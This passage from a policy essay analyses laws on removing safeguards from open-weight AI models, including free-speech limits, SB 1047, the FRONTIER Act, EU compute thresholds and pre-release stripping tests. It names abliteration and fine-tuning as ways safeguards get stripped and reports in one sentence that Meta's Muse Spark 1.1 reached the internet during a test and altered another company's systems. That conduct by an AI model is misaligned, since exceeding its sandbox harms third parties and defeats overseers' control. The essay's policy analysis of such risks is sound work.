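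A removal ban is more vulnerable to this argument than the DVD rules were. DeCSS did its damage by making a computer decrypt a disc, whether or not anybody read anything. When a model without its safeguards produces instructions for making a nerve agent, the danger comes from a person reading and understanding them. The government would be restricting the model because of the information people get from it. That interest is hard to describe as "unrelated to the suppression of free expression", the phrase courts use for intermediate scrutiny.

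Hacking is a partial exception. A model that breaks into a computer on a user's instructions acts on a machine, as DeCSS did, and Krause notes that laws against distributing viruses or ransomware don't automatically violate the First Amendment. A ban on removing hacking safeguards would therefore be easier to defend for models that carry out attacks than for models that explain them.

Mark and Scher are probably right that a file of weights is not speech in itself. That would help the government most in a dispute about who may publish the file, and less if the law banned the file because of the subjects the model will discuss.

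### Which ban is most exposed

The form most vulnerable to a free-speech challenge is a supply ban broad enough to cover papers, instructions and source code that explain how to remove safeguards. Researchers communicate through this material, and *Bernstein* and *Junger* apply most strongly to it. If the government also required permission before publication, it would create a prior restraint, which courts treat with particular suspicion. Mark and Scher argue that a government that classified AI research would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. A ban that required permission to publish papers on removing safeguards could face the same test.

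A supply ban limited to working removal tools is safer from a First Amendment challenge. Heretic's source code is readable, so a court might well apply the First Amendment, but the government could rely on *Corley* to argue that it objects only to what the program does. The outcome is less certain for models whose safeguards have already been removed, because no appeals court seems to have decided whether weights are speech.

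A ban on the act of removing safeguards is the easiest to defend, because *Green* treats breaking a lock as conduct, but it is the hardest to enforce. A ban on possession would be somewhat riskier because it would reach private reading and writing. The Supreme Court has held that the government can't punish someone merely for possessing obscene material at home, though it later allowed punishment for possessing child abuse images there.

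Any of these bans could raise a free-speech problem, whether it protects every refusal or only refusals on listed subjects. Section 1201 received intermediate scrutiny partly because it protects digital locks regardless of the content behind them. A ban on removing any refusal could be defended as equally neutral, but it would cover Perplexity's retraining of R1, and a court would probably be hostile to a law that punished a company for letting a model discuss Tiananmen Square. A closed list of subjects would avoid that result, but a challenger could argue that the list makes the law content-based and subject to strict scrutiny.

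A ban covering only a very short list of safeguards might survive a free-speech challenge. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court applied a demanding standard to a ban on training and advising foreign terrorist groups, and upheld it even for people who wanted to teach peaceful skills. Preventing mass killing is about as strong an interest as a government can have. The government would find it harder to show that the ban served that interest well, because a challenger could point to legal base models that answer the same questions.

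## What duties could fall on developers and hosts instead?

A law can also place duties on companies, such as the developer that published the weights or the data center that runs the altered copy, instead of on the person who removes a model's safeguards. These companies are much easier to find than hobbyists, and there are far fewer of them. But lawmakers disagree about how responsible a developer should be for what strangers do to its model.

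### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have made developers partly responsible for altered copies of their models. It would have applied to a "covered model", which generally meant one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations (single steps of arithmetic) at a cost of more than $100 million. Before releasing such a model, the developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent it from causing or materially enabling a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage.

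The same duty extended to "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, copies fine-tuned with less than $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations, and copies altered after training in other ways. This definition covered both fine-tuning and abliteration. If the hobbyist in Ohio had stripped the safeguards from a covered model, the duty would have fallen only on the original developer. Only someone who fine-tuned a covered model with more computing power than the $3 \times 10^{25}$ threshold, at a cost of over $10 million, would have become a developer too.

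Critics argued that this would discourage companies from publishing weights. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, objected that no developer can predict every use of a model, and that the bill would punish original developers for other people's misuse. The final text required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled, but it kept the duty of reasonable care over derivatives. It was unclear what reasonable care meant for a product whose safeguards anyone could remove, and cautious lawyers might well have advised companies to keep their weights private for that reason.

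Supporters could answer that the bill required reasonable care, not a guarantee, and that it did not cover most open-weight models. Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open-weight model at the time, had taken about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train, well under the bill's threshold, so the objection mainly concerned the next generation of models.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 for a different reason. He thought that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. California's later law, SB 53 of 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, but it has no comparable duty to prevent harm from derivatives.

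### The FRONTIER Act

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create similar duties at the federal level. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed it on July 23 as H.R. 9925, with five original cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would apply to "frontier" models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations and place greater duties on larger developers.

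| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Also publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Also submit to continuing assessment by a licensed outside organization |

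The bill lists "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification, which is a significant change in deployment that calls for an assessment of catastrophic risk. A large developer that sells access to a hosted model and later publishes the weights would have to publish a new report, with the results of its risk assessments, by the day of release. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

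A developer would therefore have to consider the risks of open release beforehand. But the bill does not list tampering among the things a safety framework must cover, so a developer might assess only the model with its safeguards intact. The Commerce Department could require frameworks to cover tampering, because the bill lets it set minimum requirements for them.

It is unclear whether the bill covers people who make small changes to an existing model. It defines a frontier developer as an "entity" that has trained a frontier model, and the computing power that counts toward the threshold includes both the original training and later fine-tuning. On a broad reading, a hobbyist who fine-tunes a model already above the threshold has trained a frontier model and must publish a report on it, with a penalty of up to $1 million for each day of delay. A narrower reading, which covers only those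 who used that much computing power themselves, seems more likely because the definition refers to the computing power the entity used. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, also told Ripon Advance that the bill focuses "only on the handful of companies" building the most advanced models. Even on the broad reading, the hobbyist could still remove the model's safeguards and post the modified version, provided that the report was honest.

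The duty to report critical safety incidents could push developers toward licenses that permit removing safeguards. These incidents include "unauthorized" modification of a frontier model's weights, and a developer must report one within 72 hours of learning about it. If Meta published a frontier model under terms that forbid removing safety measures, every stripped copy it noticed might be a reportable incident. A developer that used the MIT license would have authorized the change, so it would have nothing to report.

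The bill comes closest to a removal ban in its section on emergencies. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a developer's deployment of a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The order could depend on whether the model had specified safeguards, and it would normally cover versions that people had fine-tuned, compressed, pruned or merged with other models. But it would bind only the developer, companies connected to it, and people who knew of the order and acted in concert with them. That probably excludes a hobbyist working alone, as well as a website that hosts the hobbyist's copy, unless a court decides that the website is helping the developer. Anyone bound by an order could owe up to $10 million a day for violating it and could face ten years in prison if the violation was willful.

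The bill would also bar states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose safety test results, so a state probably could not require developers to publish tests of their own models with the safeguards removed. A state ban on removing safeguards might still be allowed, because the bill would let states regulate the use of AI through their criminal laws.

The FRONTIER Act has not become law. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) traces it to a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. In late August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was still pressing for a committee session on the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If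 the FRONTIER Act does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Europe's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, such as documenting how it was trained. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission said that someone who modifies another company's model also becomes a provider, in principle, if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If a modifier does become a provider, their duties generally cover only the modification.

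For a model trained with $10^{25}$ operations, the line is

$$\frac{1}{3} \times 10^{25} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}.$$

Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter and each word or word-piece in the data. If the hobbyist fine-tunes a model with 70 billion parameters on a million words or word-pieces, the total is

$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times 10^{6} \approx 4 \times 10^{17}.$$

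That is about one eight-millionth of the threshold, and abliteration can take even less computing power. To reach the threshold, the hobbyist would have to train the model on about eight trillion tokens.

The American thresholds are further away still. The table compares each line with the hobbyist's fine-tuning, using the narrower reading of the FRONTIER Act.

| Rule | When a modifier takes on a developer's duties | Multiple of the hobbyist's computing power |
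|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, for a model trained with $10^{25}$ operations | $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ | About 8 million |
| SB 1047 | $3 \times 10^{25}$, at a cost of over $10 million | About 70 million |
| FRONTIER Act | $10^{26}$ | About 240 million |

Removing a model's refusals could significantly change its risk, so it arguably fits the Commission's principle, but it takes far less computing power than the Commission's threshold. Lowering the threshold wouldn't fix this, because one low enough to include a hobbyist who removes refusals would also include a clinic that fine-tuned the same model on a million words of medical notes. Computing power is a reasonable way to find people who have substantially rebuilt a model, but it doesn't show whether someone removed the model's safeguards or trained it to work in Welsh.

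If a modification falls below the threshold, the original provider keeps its duties and the modifier gains none. Any protection against the removal of safeguards then has to come from measures the provider took before release.

### Making developers strip their own models

In July 2026, Adam Hadley, the executive director of Tech Against Terrorism, proposed requiring developers of the most advanced open-weight models to try to remove their own safeguards before release and publish the results. If the safeguards came off and the model was highly capable, the developer might release it only under controls or keep the weights private. California's law on easily converted pistols similarly makes manufacturers consider tampering in advance.

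Trying to remove their own models' safeguards would probably cost developers very little, since Anthropic removed GLM-5.3's for $1,200. But on current evidence the attempt would nearly always succeed, so if developers had to report only whether the safeguards came off, nearly all their reports would be the same.

A more useful report would describe what the stripped version can do. Hadley wants tests to measure a model's willingness to help separately from "uplift", the amount its help adds to what a person could find with an ordinary search. Tech Against Terrorism tried this in its pilot by comparing the models' answers with the results of equivalent web searches. It judged that 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond publicly available information. Nine gave accurate instructions that someone could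 act on. A developer could run the same comparison on a stripped version of its own model to find out whether losing the safeguards would matter.

Hadley knew of no major open-weight release that had come with a published test of whether its safeguards could resist removal, though OpenAI came close when it deliberately fine-tuned gpt-oss for harm. OpenAI's test is arguably more informative than an attempt at abliteration alone, because it also accounts for users who add knowledge the original model lacked.

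A duty to publish can produce uninformative documents. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, notes that xAI complies with California's transparency law by publishing a "barebones" framework that describes its risk mitigation in general terms. Bullock also worries that auditors could compete to be the least troublesome under Illinois's audit law, because AI companies pay their own auditors. A law requiring developers to test whether their safeguards can be stripped would need to specify which dangers to test and how hard the testers must try. Otherwise, a developer could make a half-hearted attempt and announce that its safeguards had held.

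### Checks by the companies that run models

Hadley would also place duties on companies further down the supply chain, including the websites that host weights. The main candidates are inference providers, which run models on their own hardware for paying customers. They would carry out proportionate checks on customers who make large-scale use of models whose safeguards have been removed.

This duty targets the large models that few people can run at home. A provider that offers a selection of models could keep a list of known versions with their safeguards removed and ask anyone who wanted one for their identity and purpose. A security firm could easily answer those questions. A company that rents out bare machines would find this harder, because it may not see which files its customers load. It could check files against a list of known ones, but compressing a model again changes the file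 so that it no longer matches, and customers with confidential data would object to closer inspection.

SB 1047 contained an earlier version of this idea. It would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough capacity to train a covered model, and to keep records about them. Very few customers rent that much, but running a stripped copy of GLM-5.3 takes far less, so a legislature that adopted Hadley's proposal would have to set a much lower threshold and accept that many more customers would face questions. It could limit the burden by requiring checks only when a provider knows, or has good reason to suspect, that a model has been stripped. Like most rules based on knowledge, however, this would give providers an incentive not to look.

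### The US voluntary review

In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order calling for voluntary government reviews of advanced AI models before release. The White House did not plan to publish the framework for these reviews, but people briefed on it described it to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and its text expressly disclaims any restriction on open models after release. Officials would have 30 days to review a model, during which a participating developer would limit its employees' access to the model and log who used it.

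The exclusion may not be permanent. In August, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials had told AI companies they were considering adding open-weight models.

One practical argument for leaving open-weight models out is that a voluntary review works on companies that want the US government's goodwill, and many of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese. In Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". Companies also feared that a review would lead to restrictions. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that Nvidia, IBM, Microsoft, Mozilla, Meta and others signed a letter opposing extra limits on open weights.

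The practical argument does not justify exempting American open-weight models. MacCarthy gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1, a closed model, got onto the internet during a cybersecurity test through a testing company's error and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. Under the reported framework, the government could review version 1.1 but not version 1.2, although both might misbehave in the same way.

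The exemption is also a mistake because review before release matters more for an open-weight model than for a closed one. In June the government used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it. No such order could withdraw a model that people had already downloaded.

MacCarthy answers the objection that users can strip a model's safeguards after its review by arguing that people can also fine-tune away the safeguards of closed models, and that this is no reason to do without safeguards. But MacCarthy does not account for the control that a closed model's provider keeps over its customers. A better answer is to have reviewers also examine a stripped version, as Hadley would have developers do.

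The government's next step was also voluntary. On September 29, Trump and the heads of six companies, including Meta and Nvidia, signed an accord that commits the companies to internal controls and outside auditors, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The same month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

### Would strict duties end open release?

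No known safeguard reliably survives tampering, so a developer required to guarantee that every altered copy behaves well could comply only by keeping its weights private. Even a weaker duty might have that effect if the penalties were large and the standard vague. Companies like Meta can also earn money from closed models, so they might stop publishing weights. This would mostly hurt people who have no interest in removing safeguards, and countries that can't train advanced models of their own.

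The best reply is that the strict duties need to apply only to models with dangerous capabilities. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and wants safety tests for sufficiently powerful models, whether open or closed. A developer would test its model with the safeguards off. If the model still couldn't give serious help with a listed harm, the developer could publish it without having to prevent anyone from removing the safeguards. OpenAI's release of gpt-oss followed roughly this pattern.

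This reply is convincing for most of today's models, but it weakens as models improve. In the joint US and British evaluation, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a test attack, against 28.5 for the most capable American systems. Kimi K3's successor was far better at hacking, even after Moonshot's filtering. A fixed limit on hacking ability would soon rule out the best open-weight models, and defenders would lose access to them too. Supporters of a capability trigger should admit that it could end open release at the frontier, at least in some fields.

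How many open releases such a duty would prevent would depend on what counts as added danger. If the law considered each model alone, developers could not publish one that matched what people had already downloaded. If it counted only the help a model gives beyond existing open models, each release would make the next one easier to justify. The FRONTIER Act leans toward the first, stricter approach. It disregards information that is publicly accessible in a similar form, but only if the source is not an AI model of this general kind. However, it also defines acceptable risk as risk that a model's expected benefits outweigh, so a developer could still argue for open release.

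Developers would need to know the limit before release, because they can't recall the weights afterward to correct a mistake. The reported US framework would make this difficult. According to Axios, it doesn't clearly define a state-of-the-art model or a national security risk, and the government's method for testing hacking ability is classified.

A legislature could also require a delay instead of a refusal. Moonshot began serving Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and published the weights on July 27. The American and British evaluators released their preliminary assessment on July 23. A law could require a similar interval for any model above a published capability line, so that outsiders could test it while the developer could still withhold the weights. Eleven days is probably too short for a careful test of biological risks, but even a few months would burden open developers much less than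 a duty to answer for every copy. A US law could impose the wait on American companies fairly easily. Applying it to Moonshot would depend on China's cooperation or on the company's wish to keep American customers.
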